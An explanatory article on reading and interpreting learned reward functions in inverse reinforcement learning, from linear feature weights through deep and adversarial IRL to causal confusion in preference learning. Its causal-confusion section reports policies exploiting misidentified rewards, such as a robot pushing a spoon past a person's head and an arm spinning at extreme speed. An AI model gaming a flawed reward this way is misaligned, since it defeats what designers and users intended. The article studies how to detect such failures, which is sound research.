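# Interpretability of learned reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

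## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and when is its reward easy to read?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the reward an agent seems to be pursuing from its observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem arises when people can perform a task more easily than they can define success at it. Driving is the usual example. Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but did not trust themselves to write down a reward function for driving well.

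The idea of IRL predates the name. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of it for control systems in 1964, and economists have long estimated preferences from people's choices over time, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that literature with IRL.

A learned reward is interpretable to the extent that a person can work out what makes it high or low. This matters because a reward can fit all the observed behaviour and still depend on the wrong thing. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few quantities with known meanings, a person can start by reading the weights, though even these need careful interpretation. A neural network that computes reward from camera images has no short list of weights on quantities with known meanings.

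### States, rewards and demonstrations

A commuter drives across town to an office. The *state* at each moment is where the car is, how fast it is going, and where the other cars are. In each state the driver picks an *action*, such as turning left or changing lanes, which leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state, or each step from one state to the next, a number for how desirable it is. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the first twenty minutes of a drive. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards counting for less if the analyst uses a discount factor. A *demonstration* is a trajectory from the person whose reward function the algorithm is meant to infer.

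Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem in the form the field still uses: given observed, optimal behaviour, find the reward function. They had in mind teaching machines skills by example and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. In the second use, the reward itself is of interest.

"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always has more than one member, since any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal. Any IRL method therefore needs a further assumption to choose one.

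### Linear rewards and feature matching

The standard early assumption was that the reward is a weighted sum:

r(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state s, which are quantities that a designer chose and whose meaning is known, and w is a list with one weight for each feature. Suppose the commuter's reward has two features, kilometres of progress toward the office and near misses with other cars, with weights +1 and −5. Route A covers 10 km in the first twenty minutes with one near miss, so its return is 10 − 5 = 5. Route B covers 8 km in the same time with no near misses, so its return is 8. One near miss cancels out five kilometres of progress. Anyone can see that trade-off in the weights and object to it without running any software, which is most of what people mean when they call a linear reward readable.

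Abbeel and Ng built their method on this form. A policy's feature totals are the amounts of each feature it accumulates, averaged over many trajectories, with later occurrences discounted. The policy's expected return is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with the same totals have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. An algorithm can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator by matching the demonstrator's feature totals, which is called feature matching.

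The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the pool. When the margin falls below a chosen tolerance, at least one policy in the pool performs within that tolerance of the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward. This guarantee covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's actual weights.

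They nonetheless printed the weights from a driving simulator, which are among the earliest learned rewards that a reader can inspect. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The reward was learned from these demonstrations, using 15 hand-defined features that described which lane the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. Nobody had written down a true reward to compare it with.

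| Driving style | Average of the collision feature in the demonstration | Weight on collision | Weight on left lane | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | −0.1056 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 |
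| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.1079 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0094 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 |

The last two rows show that weights can reveal intentions that a record of behaviour doesn't. The driver collided equally often in both styles. In one, the driver steered back on to the road to hit cars, and in the other, the driver stayed in lane and hit whatever was there. The collision weight is clearly positive for the first style and close to zero for the second, which matches the two intentions.

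Some numbers in the same table should not be read literally. In the middle-lane style, the penalty on the right lane is nearly twice the penalty on the left, though the description of the style included no preference between them. The researchers also chose the weights by inspecting the policies from 30 iterations and picking one they liked. They claimed only that the values "generally make intuitive sense".

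### The maximum-entropy model

Real drivers are inconsistent, and often no useful set of weights makes everything they do optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming a noisy demonstrator, for whom better trajectories are more probable:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula assumes that each action has only one possible outcome; the version for uncertain outcomes is an approximation. Trajectories with equal returns are equally probable, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The name "maximum entropy" comes from information theory. Of the many distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature counts,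 this one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no preference beyond what the match requires.

Learning means adjusting the weights until the demonstrations are as probable as possible. Each adjustment follows the gradient, which is the demonstrator's average feature counts minus the counts expected under the current weights. If the driver has fewer near misses than expected, the weight on near misses goes down, and if the driver makes more progress than expected, the weight on progress goes up. The adjustments stop when the two sets of counts are equal, so this method also matches features, but it yields a single set of weights.

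Suppose the commuter can also take Route C, a quiet detour that covers 4 km without a near miss, for a return of 4. With returns of 5, 8 and 4, the formula gives Route A a probability of 4.7%, Route B 93.6% and Route C 1.7%. An algorithm receives a long record of a driver who chooses routes at these frequencies, and it starts with both weights at zero. All three routes are then equally likely, so the expected counts are 7.33 km and 0.33 near misses. The driver's actual averages are 8.02 km and 0.05 near misses. The gradient therefore has the correct sign for both features, at +0.69 for progress and −0.29 for near misses.

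In this small world, the algorithm arrives at weights of exactly +1 on progress and −5 on near misses. The logarithm of the ratio between two routes' probabilities equals the difference between their returns, so comparing B with C determines the weight on progress, and comparing B with A then determines the weight on near misses. Without Route C, the weights would be ambiguous, since 0 and −3 explain the choice between A and B just as well. Readable weights therefore depend on demonstrators having faced choices that separate the effects of the features.

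The learned weights also depend on how people are assumed to choose. An older model applies the exponential formula to one turn at a time, using the value of the best route after each turn. Ziebart and colleagues compared it with their own model on three equally good paths, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each path a third of the probability, while the turn-by-turn model gives 50% to the path that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. If drivers actually use each path a third of the time, the turn-by-turn model can fit their behavior only by assigning the lone path a return about 0.7 lower than the others. Someone reading those weights would wrongly conclude that the drivers dislike that path.

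The demonstrations in the 2008 study were GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The input was 22 hand-defined counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and the true reward was unknown. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under the learned weights overlapped with the driver's route for 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues made the weights easier to interpret by converting them to seconds, so that someone such as a dispatcher could dispute them. They set the weight of a mile of interstate to the time it takes at 65 miles per hour, about 55 seconds, and expressed the other weights on the same scale. Each additional road segment on a route, for example, counted as an extra 1.4 seconds.

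### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations are not the only evidence. In preference-based reward learning a person looks at two trajectories and judges which is better, and an algorithm infers a reward from many such judgements. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A is preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

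This has the same form as the maximum-entropy model with only two trajectories to choose from. A judge who shares the commuter's reward would prefer Route B to Route A about 95% of the time. In practice, the difference is that the denominator for a comparison sums over two trajectories, while the denominator for a demonstration sums over everything the driver might have done, because a demonstration is an implicit choice among all those options. IRL takes so much computation because it has to compute this larger sum.

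In both formulas, only differences in return affect the probabilities. Doubling the commuter's weights to +2 and −10 leaves the exchange rate between near misses and kilometres unchanged, but raises the predicted preference for Route B from 95% to 99.8%. Large weights may therefore reflect strong desires or merely consistent choices. Rawat and Rust describe a third reading, common in economics, in which the apparent noise comes from circumstances that the chooser can see but the analyst cannot.

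### How readable weights mislead

Now suppose a brake light comes on at every near miss and at no other time, and the designer includes it as a third feature. Weights of −5 on near misses and 0 on the brake light fit the data perfectly, but so do 0 and −5, or −2.5 and −2.5. Each recorded trajectory has the same return under all three weightings, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

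The learned weights depend on details of the algorithm that are unrelated to the driver. The gradient is always the same for both features, so an algorithm that starts from zero ends at −2.5 for each. A penalty on the squares of the weights also favours the even split, while a penalty on their absolute sizes is the same for all three. A reader who compares the reported −2.5 with the +1 on progress would conclude that the driver would give up two and a half kilometres to avoid a near miss, when the driver would actually give up five.

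The three versions give different rewards once the situation changes. If the bulb fails, a reward based only on the brake light no longer penalizes near misses. If the driver brakes gently at a junction, the same reward subtracts five even though there was no near miss. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses a similar example, in which a system that watches people drive learns to reward braking only when the dashboard's brake indicator is lit. This kind of error, relying on something that accompanies the true cause, is called causal confusion. A linear reward does not prevent it, but does list "brake light" among its features, where somebody may notice it.

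A simpler problem is that the size of a weight depends on the feature's units. If the designer records progress in metres, the weight on progress becomes 0.001 while the near-miss weight stays at −5, but the reward is exactly the same. Ranking features by the size of their weights therefore makes no sense until the features share a scale, which is the reason for the conversion to seconds.

Missing features do more damage, because the remaining features absorb their effect. Ziebart and colleagues mentioned drivers who avoid a certain road only at rush hour, or a steep road only in winter. Their 22 counts could not express either habit. If the weights on road type or speed limit have to account for such habits, those weights will be wrong. Abbeel and Ng proved that performance degrades gracefully when the features cannot quite express the true reward, but they did not prove the same for the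 weights.

Pooling several demonstrators has a similar effect. The taxi weights describe 25 drivers at once and might fit none of them. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort mixed demonstrations into groups and learn separate weights for each group, along with a shared set of forbidden places. They tested the method on 20 demonstrations from two simulated travellers, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, on a small grid with hand-defined terrain types and known true weights. The method found the water tiles that neither traveller could enter. It also marked ordinary tiles as forbidden where neither traveller had gone, because demonstrations carry little information about unvisited places.

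### A gate in Nottingham

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023) is a routing study and the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. It also contains the best-documented case of people learning something from a learned reward. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips that people made with navigation switched on. The road graph had 200 million states, and its features included predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type. The true reward was unknown.

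The team compared three kinds of reward: a weighted sum of features, a small neural network, and a reward with a separate adjustable number for each of the road graph's 360 million links. Training penalized the size of these numbers, which tends to push most of them to zero, so the others are easy to spot.

One exception was in Nottingham. The map data listed a convenient road as private property because of a large gate, so the existing system penalized it heavily and sent drivers down a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people drove through anyway. IRL learned a large positive reward for that link, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. Spokane had the opposite error. The data marked a stretch with flexible posts as drivable, and IRL learned a strongly negative reward there. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) recommends, as a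 general method, looking for road segments where the learned reward differs most from the old one.

This readable component was no drag on accuracy. In nine test cities, with the team's best training method, the weighted sum reproduced a driver's exact route 45.5% of the time, the neural network 46.3%, and the link-by-link reward 49.3%. (The link-by-link reward did much worse at assigning probabilities to the routes drivers took, and the best results came from adding it to the network.)

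But the number on the Nottingham link shows only that drivers value the road more than the map data would suggest. Somebody still has to look at the place to find out about the gate. Barnes and colleagues chose their examples from the largest corrections, so the cases do not establish how often a large correction marks a data error. Some corrections must have other causes, since the team expected the reward to pick up quirks of the demonstrations that do not reflect what travellers want.

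### Three things one may want to know

A person reading a reward function may want to know which inputs matter to it, what rule combines them (such as "one point per kilometre, minus five per near miss"), or what behaviour it encourages. The Nottingham link was a success at the first kind of reading, in which the engineers looked for links with unusual numbers.

In a linear reward, the first two are nearly the same task because the weights show both, but the third still takes extra work. The commuter's reward favours Route B over Route A, but if B were closed it would favour A, despite its near miss, over the slow and safe Route C. One has to compare the returns of the available routes to find this out, because the weights alone don't show it. An input can also have a large weight and never affect a decision, if every available route contains the same amount of it.

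Michaud and colleagues give several reasons to examine a learned reward directly, as well as training a policy on it and watching the behaviour. When a trained policy does badly, it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the training failed, and inspecting the reward can show which. Researchers can also inspect the reward before they train or deploy a policy. Goals may also be simpler than the means of reaching them. They illustrate this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns a local friend will take on the way to the airport, but can confidently predict that they will arrive there.

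Route-finding is a concrete example of this last argument. A reward that applies to every destination needs one number for each state and action, while a table of policies needs a separate set of numbers for each destination. Economists have a related motive. Rawat and Rust cite a model of Danish car ownership that inferred buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and used them to predict behaviour under lower taxes. Past choices alone could not have supported that prediction, because there was little historical evidence of behaviour under lower taxes.

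It is uncertain how far the argument from simplicity extends. Michaud and colleagues present it as an expectation about increasingly capable systems, not a measurement, and they accept that human goals are too complicated to write out by hand. Google's reward contains 360 million numbers, more than anyone will read. Reading a reward's values also may not show which behavior it favors. Potential shaping changes the reward of individual steps without changing the ranking of policies, so two rewards can look different but favor the same driving. Even someone who understands a reward perfectly may not know what an imperfectly trained policy will do, so examining the reward cannot replace testing the policy.

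When nobody has supplied a short list of features, researchers have two broad ways to make a reward understandable. They can train the reward first and then compute a *post-hoc explanation* of it, such as a picture showing which parts of an image the reward is most sensitive to. Or they can make the reward *interpretable by design* by learning it in a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree or a short program.

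## What changes when a neural network learns the reward from raw input?

A hand-defined reward leaves out any feature its designer didn't think of, and the omission distorts the weights on the others. Designers try to prevent this by adding features, which can become very specific. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) cites a table-tennis study whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow. Writing the whole reward by hand is no easier. When Finn and colleagues tried this for a robot that puts a plate in a dish rack, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

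Reward features are harder to design by hand when the input is an image. A camera frame is a long list of brightness values, and nobody can write "near miss" as a formula over them. A designer would first have to build a detector for the other cars, and the reward would leave out anything it didn't pick up. In end-to-end reward learning, a neural network computes the reward directly from raw input and learns its own features in the process.

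### Passing visit counts back through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the noisy demonstrator of Ziebart and colleagues but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The network takes a description of each state and computes a reward for it.
2. A planning algorithm finds the noisy policy that goes with those rewards.
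3. The algorithm follows this policy forward from the starting state and works out how often it would visit each state.
4. It subtracts these expected visits from the demonstrator's actual visits, state by state.
5. It passes the differences back through the network and adjusts the network's weights.

Suppose the commuter crosses a certain bridge on 80% of trips, while the current rewards predict 50%. The difference for the bridge is +0.3, so its reward should go up. The network has no separate number for the bridge, however. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works out how much each weight θ affects each state's reward, and the algorithm then adds up the effects:

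gradient = Σ (actual visits to s − expected visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

The sum covers all states s, and the last term is the change in the reward of s for a small change in θ. When the reward is linear, that term is the value of a feature, so the formula reduces to the demonstrator's feature counts minus the expected counts. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the linear method is therefore a special case of theirs in which the network has a single layer.

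Raising the bridge's reward also changes the reward of every state that the network processes in a similar way. This lets the network generalize to bridges it has never seen, but nobody chose which states it treats as similar.

The experiments used two small grid worlds with known true rewards. A program generated the demonstrations, in which 30% of the actions were random. In one world, Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue, and a cell's reward depends on the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the nine colours cannot express this rule, because turning a given cell blue always changes the sum by the same amount. The network recovered the rule with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations.

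In a further test, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the hand-defined features with what they called raw input, a grid showing which objects were in which cells rather than a camera image. The network needed more demonstrations than it did with the hand-defined features, but its performance approached that of a network with the ideal features. It could not do better in these worlds because the true reward was computed from those features. The researchers expected learned features to matter more for real images, where any hand-made summary loses information.

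### Guided cost learning

Steps 2 and 3 require a model of the world small enough to solve repeatedly. That is feasible for a grid of 32 by 32 cells but not for a robot arm, which moves continuously and touches objects whose physics nobody has written down. The obstacle is Z, the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. Finn and colleagues estimated it from M sampled trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(τ)) / q(τ)

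Here q(τ) is the probability of drawing trajectory τ, and dividing by it corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on q. The commuter's three routes have returns of 5, 8 and 4, which makes Z about 3,184. If the algorithm picks routes with equal probability, a single sample gives an estimate of 445, 8,943 or 164, depending on the route. If it picks them with the probabilities of the maximum-entropy model, every sample gives exactly Z.

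Those ideal probabilities depend on the reward that the algorithm is still trying to learn. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between the two. It improves a policy under the current reward, uses the policy's trajectories to estimate Z, updates the reward network, and goes back to the policy. ("Cost" is the engineers' word for negative reward.)

A flexible network can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties, one for rewards that change abruptly over time and one for rewards that fail to rise steadily during a demonstration. Both are sensible for a task with a clear end point. But if the learned reward climbs smoothly towards the goal, a reader cannot tell how much of that shape comes from the demonstrator and how much from the penalties.

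The method was tested on a real two-armed robot, with 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person moved the arm by hand. The true reward was unknown. The harder task was pouring almonds from one cup into another. For this task, the reward network received the gripper's position and velocity, along with the coordinates of visual landmarks that a second network had learned to extract from camera images. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time with this reward network, but never with a simpler reward that used the same inputs and had no hidden layers.

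The policy that reached 84.7% success was trained alongside the reward. When the researchers froze the reward and trained a new policy on it for new cup positions, success fell to 34%, although the same test on the plate task gave 100%. They concluded that for complex skills the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and noted that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is reasonable if the goal is to pour almonds into a cup, but the reward may hold little general information about what the demonstrator wanted.

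They also tried to learn a reward directly from pixels, and reported in a footnote that the problem was "too underdetermined to succeed".

### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn rewards that still work when the environment changes. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy against a classifier, or discriminator, which looks at a single step and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator:

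D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

In this formula, π is the probability that the current policy takes that action in that state, and f is the output of a network. Suppose the policy takes a certain turn 20% of the time and exp(f) is 0.6. Then D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the step came from the demonstrator. The policy's reward for each step is log D − log(1 − D). This is positive here, so the policy learns to take the turn more often. Once it does so 60% of the time, D is 0.5, meaning the step is equally likely to have come from the demonstrator or the policy under the classifier's estimate.

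At that point f is simply the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes the action. It works as a reward, but it describes habits rather than aims. The turn scores highly because it leads somewhere good, and it would go on scoring highly if roadworks closed the street beyond it. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g depends only on the current state s, while h is a potential-shaping term that captures the value of moving from s to the next state s'. g provably equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, every action has a single possible outcome, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches its optimum.

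In all the AIRL experiments, the true reward was known but hidden from the algorithm, and the demonstrations came from a policy trained on that reward. In small random worlds with 16 states, the learned reward g matched the true reward, whereas a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned something close to the demonstrator's behavior. In a maze whose wall moved after training, the state-only version of AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run and then lost the use of its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. A policy that had only copied the demonstrator scored −58.8 when transferred to the disabled ant.

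Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On a standard running task where the environment did not change, the state-only reward led to a score of 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted reward.

AIRL separates what the demonstrator wants from how the environment works, which removes one obstacle to interpreting the reward, but it doesn't make g itself interpretable. In the maze, a state is a position in two dimensions, so Fu and colleagues could draw the whole reward as a map and see that it peaked near the goal. The ant's reward can't be drawn this way because its state includes the angles and speeds of all its joints. Something went wrong in the run that scored 130.3, but the score isn't enough to determine whether the reward or the training of the new policy was at fault.

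### What a reader can no longer look up

A linear reward applies the same weight, such as −5 per near miss, in every situation. A network can penalise a near miss on the motorway by the equivalent of five kilometres and a near miss in a car park by the equivalent of one. This difference may well match what drivers want, but no single weight in the network represents it.

Binaryworld is a small example of this difficulty. If three cells in the block are blue and one more turns blue, the reward goes up. If four are blue, the same change takes the reward from positive to negative, and if five are blue, it brings the reward back up to zero. Each cell's effect depends on the other eight, so no single weight can describe it, even though the rule fits in one sentence when stated as a count of blue cells. A network that has learned the rule must compute something equivalent, but it may spread the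 calculation over many units, none of which is labeled "number of blue cells".

The network's weights are also partly arbitrary. In the most common type of network, doubling all the weights going into a hidden unit and halving all the weights coming out of it doesn't change any reward. The networks Finn and colleagues used in their simulated tasks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards but already too many to read. With pixels as input, even the first layer doesn't help explain the reward, because a driver doesn't care about the brightness of pixel 4,012.

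| | Weighted sum of hand-defined features | Network that forms its own features |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Limited to trade-offs among the listed features | Can represent counts, thresholds and combinations that nobody listed |
| Data needed | Less, because the designer has already decided what might matter | More demonstrations, or extra assumptions such as smoothness |
| Transfer | Works where the features still cover what matters | Uneven: 100% on the plate task, 34% on pouring, under half the true reward's score on the disabled ant |
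| Readability | Weights state the trade-offs, though units and correlated features can mislead | Needs a separate explanation, or a different form of reward |

The extra flexibility does not always help much. In Google's routing study, the small network was only slightly better than the weighted sum at matching drivers' exact routes.

IRL produces a reward function that ought to contain the reasons behind behaviour, but when that function is a neural network, researchers still have to extract those reasons. Two recent surveys give different but compatible impressions of how interpretable the results are. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, write that IRL offers "a deeper level of interpretability" than copying behaviour, because it looks for the reasons behind it. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists interpretability,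 along with safety and generalization, among the persistent problems of IRL in end-to-end driving.

Some roboticists now try to restore a designer's knowledge while keeping the network. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person supplies demonstrations and an instruction in everyday language, and a language model (GPT-4o) marks which components of the robot's state are relevant to the instruction. Training then penalizes the reward network for responding to the other components. The marked components form a short list that anyone can check. The method requires state components that can be described in words, so it does not apply directly to pixels.

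### High accuracy on the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that testing a reward network on unseen data, instead of reading the network itself, can fail badly. They learned rewards from preferences rather than demonstrations, and their inputs were state variables such as positions, speeds and forces rather than images. A known true reward supplied the preference labels, so every mistake was visible.

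The simulated tasks were moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task the researchers took a well-trained policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories. Comparing every pair gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a reward network on these and tested it on pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

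| Task | Reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

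The last two columns show that, in each task, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy that did worse. Poor training therefore does not explain the worse performance, because training did find policies that scored highly on the learned reward.

In the feeding task, one input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis. If positions in front of the mouth are negative, −10 is ten centimetres in front, 0 is at the mouth and +10 is ten centimetres behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in either direction. But nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where larger values are also closer to zero, and the network learned to reward larger values. Under that rule, a spoon behind the person's head scores better than one in the mouth, so the robot pushed the spoon towards the head and past it.

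The test pairs could not expose this mistake because they came from the same kind of trajectories. A list of the inputs that matter would not have exposed it either, because the mistake was in the rule the reward applied to the distance to the mouth. The reward should depend on that distance, so a reviewer would have approved it as an input.

Tien and colleagues diagnosed the flaw in the learned reward with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each input affects the output. They computed the map on a trajectory from the badly behaved policy. The effect of the spoon's position stayed positive throughout, when it should have turned negative once the spoon was behind the head. A map computed on a typical training trajectory would not have revealed the flaw, because the spoon stays in front of the face, where a positive effect is correct.

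In the reaching task, the trained policy folded the arm up and spun it as fast as it could. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive effect on reward. This effect made little difference at ordinary speeds, but the policy reached speeds far beyond any in the data, where the effect produced a large reward. How much an input matters therefore depends on how far a policy can change it.

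Eight of the 13 input numbers in this task were irrelevant to the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and the more of them remained, the worse it performed. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the error there involved a relevant input. A mask like the one in *Masked IRL* would have the same limitation, since it identifies which inputs matter but not how they affect the reward.

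Scratching was the hardest case. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. The inputs contained all the necessary information, but success depended on a combination of contact, movement and limited force. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully, which is the kind of hand-defined feature that end-to-end learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

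Leaving out relevant information did even more damage. In a separate feeding comparison, success was 97.3% when the reward network's input included the food and 4.0% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward without information about the food still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information mattered mainly for learning the reward.

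Higher accuracy did not reliably mean a better reward. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than networks with 98.5%. In one comparison, a larger network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward on the training states, but further from it on the states that the new policy visited. Tien and colleagues tried adding a penalty for visiting states unlike those in the training data, but performance got worse.

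This failure does not occur on every task. On a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from the larger datasets was roughly right. The policy trained on the largest dataset still ran poorly, but it scored well below the good policy under the learned reward, which suggests that the problem lay in training the policy rather than in the reward.

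It is unclear how far these results apply to rewards learned from demonstrations. Guided cost learning and AIRL have a safeguard that this experiment lacked, because they keep comparing the demonstrator with the current policy during training. If the arm began to spin, the spinning would enter the training data as something the demonstrator does not do, and the reward for it should fall. This safeguard ends with training, so anyone who reuses the reward in a new setting, as in the pouring test, relies on a fixed network in situations that may be absent from its training data.

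### Later work on causal confusion

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks in which a misleading cue accompanies the true goal. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded trajectories go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success. A reward network may then learn to assign high reward to still water, so the agent can earn reward by standing still anywhere.

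One proposed method asks for preferences about the trajectories that would most reduce the network's uncertainty, and sorts these trajectories into a complete ranking. In a task where the agent has to avoid lava, this raised the average true return over five runs from 8.7 with the standard method to 17.7. The standard method's average was low largely because the network relied on the wrong cue in some runs, while other runs went well. Someone who trained only one network would not know whether it had learned the wrong cue. The new method did not reliably help on every task, and all the methods did poorly on one that involved finding a door.

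Researchers have since found the same problem in rewards for language models, which are also learned from preferences. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a constructed test in which the model must choose the odd one out of five foods. If every training question contains four fruits and one other item, choosing the item that is not a fruit always gives the right answer. A reward model trained on these questions often did no better than chance on questions about other foods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats an answer's length and style as cues of this kind, and tries to separate them inside the network from whatever makes an answer good.

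*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test to the camera-based case. A simulated robot arm has to pick up the larger of two boxes, and in the training comparisons the larger box is always the same colour. The reward network takes images as input, and the researchers know that the correct choice depends on size. Each preference comes with a reason in words, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal space, and the method splits the reward into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and discourages the remainder from doing so.

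Across their experiments, Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of the comparison methods when conditions changed, for instance when the boxes swapped colours. This suggests that a sentence of explanation can supply information that a preference alone lacks. The explanation also gives part of the reward a name, which most reward networks lack. The name still needs checking, because if every comparison that mentions the large box shows a large red one, the training objective alone does not prevent the network from encoding redness in the direction labelled "large".

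## If many rewards explain the same behaviour, which one should be explained?

A learned reward can look wrong even when it contains no mistake, because many different reward functions favour exactly the same behaviour and training may end at any of them. Some of the learned values therefore reflect what the demonstrator wants, while others depend only on which of these functions the algorithm happened to reach.

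### How potential shaping cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one family of changes to a reward is always harmless. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for every step from s to s' as follows:

R'(s, s') = R(s, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The first step of a trajectory gains γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step gains γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), but the return discounts that step by γ, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same thing happens at every later state, which leaves:

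new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

A policy does not affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same.

Suppose a traveller in A can wait there or go to B, and from B can go to a goal G, where the trip ends. The only reward is 1 for entering G, and γ is 0.9. We then add shaping with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(G) = 0.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
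|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Step from B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1 |
| Waiting one step in A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Return of going from A to G | 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.1 |
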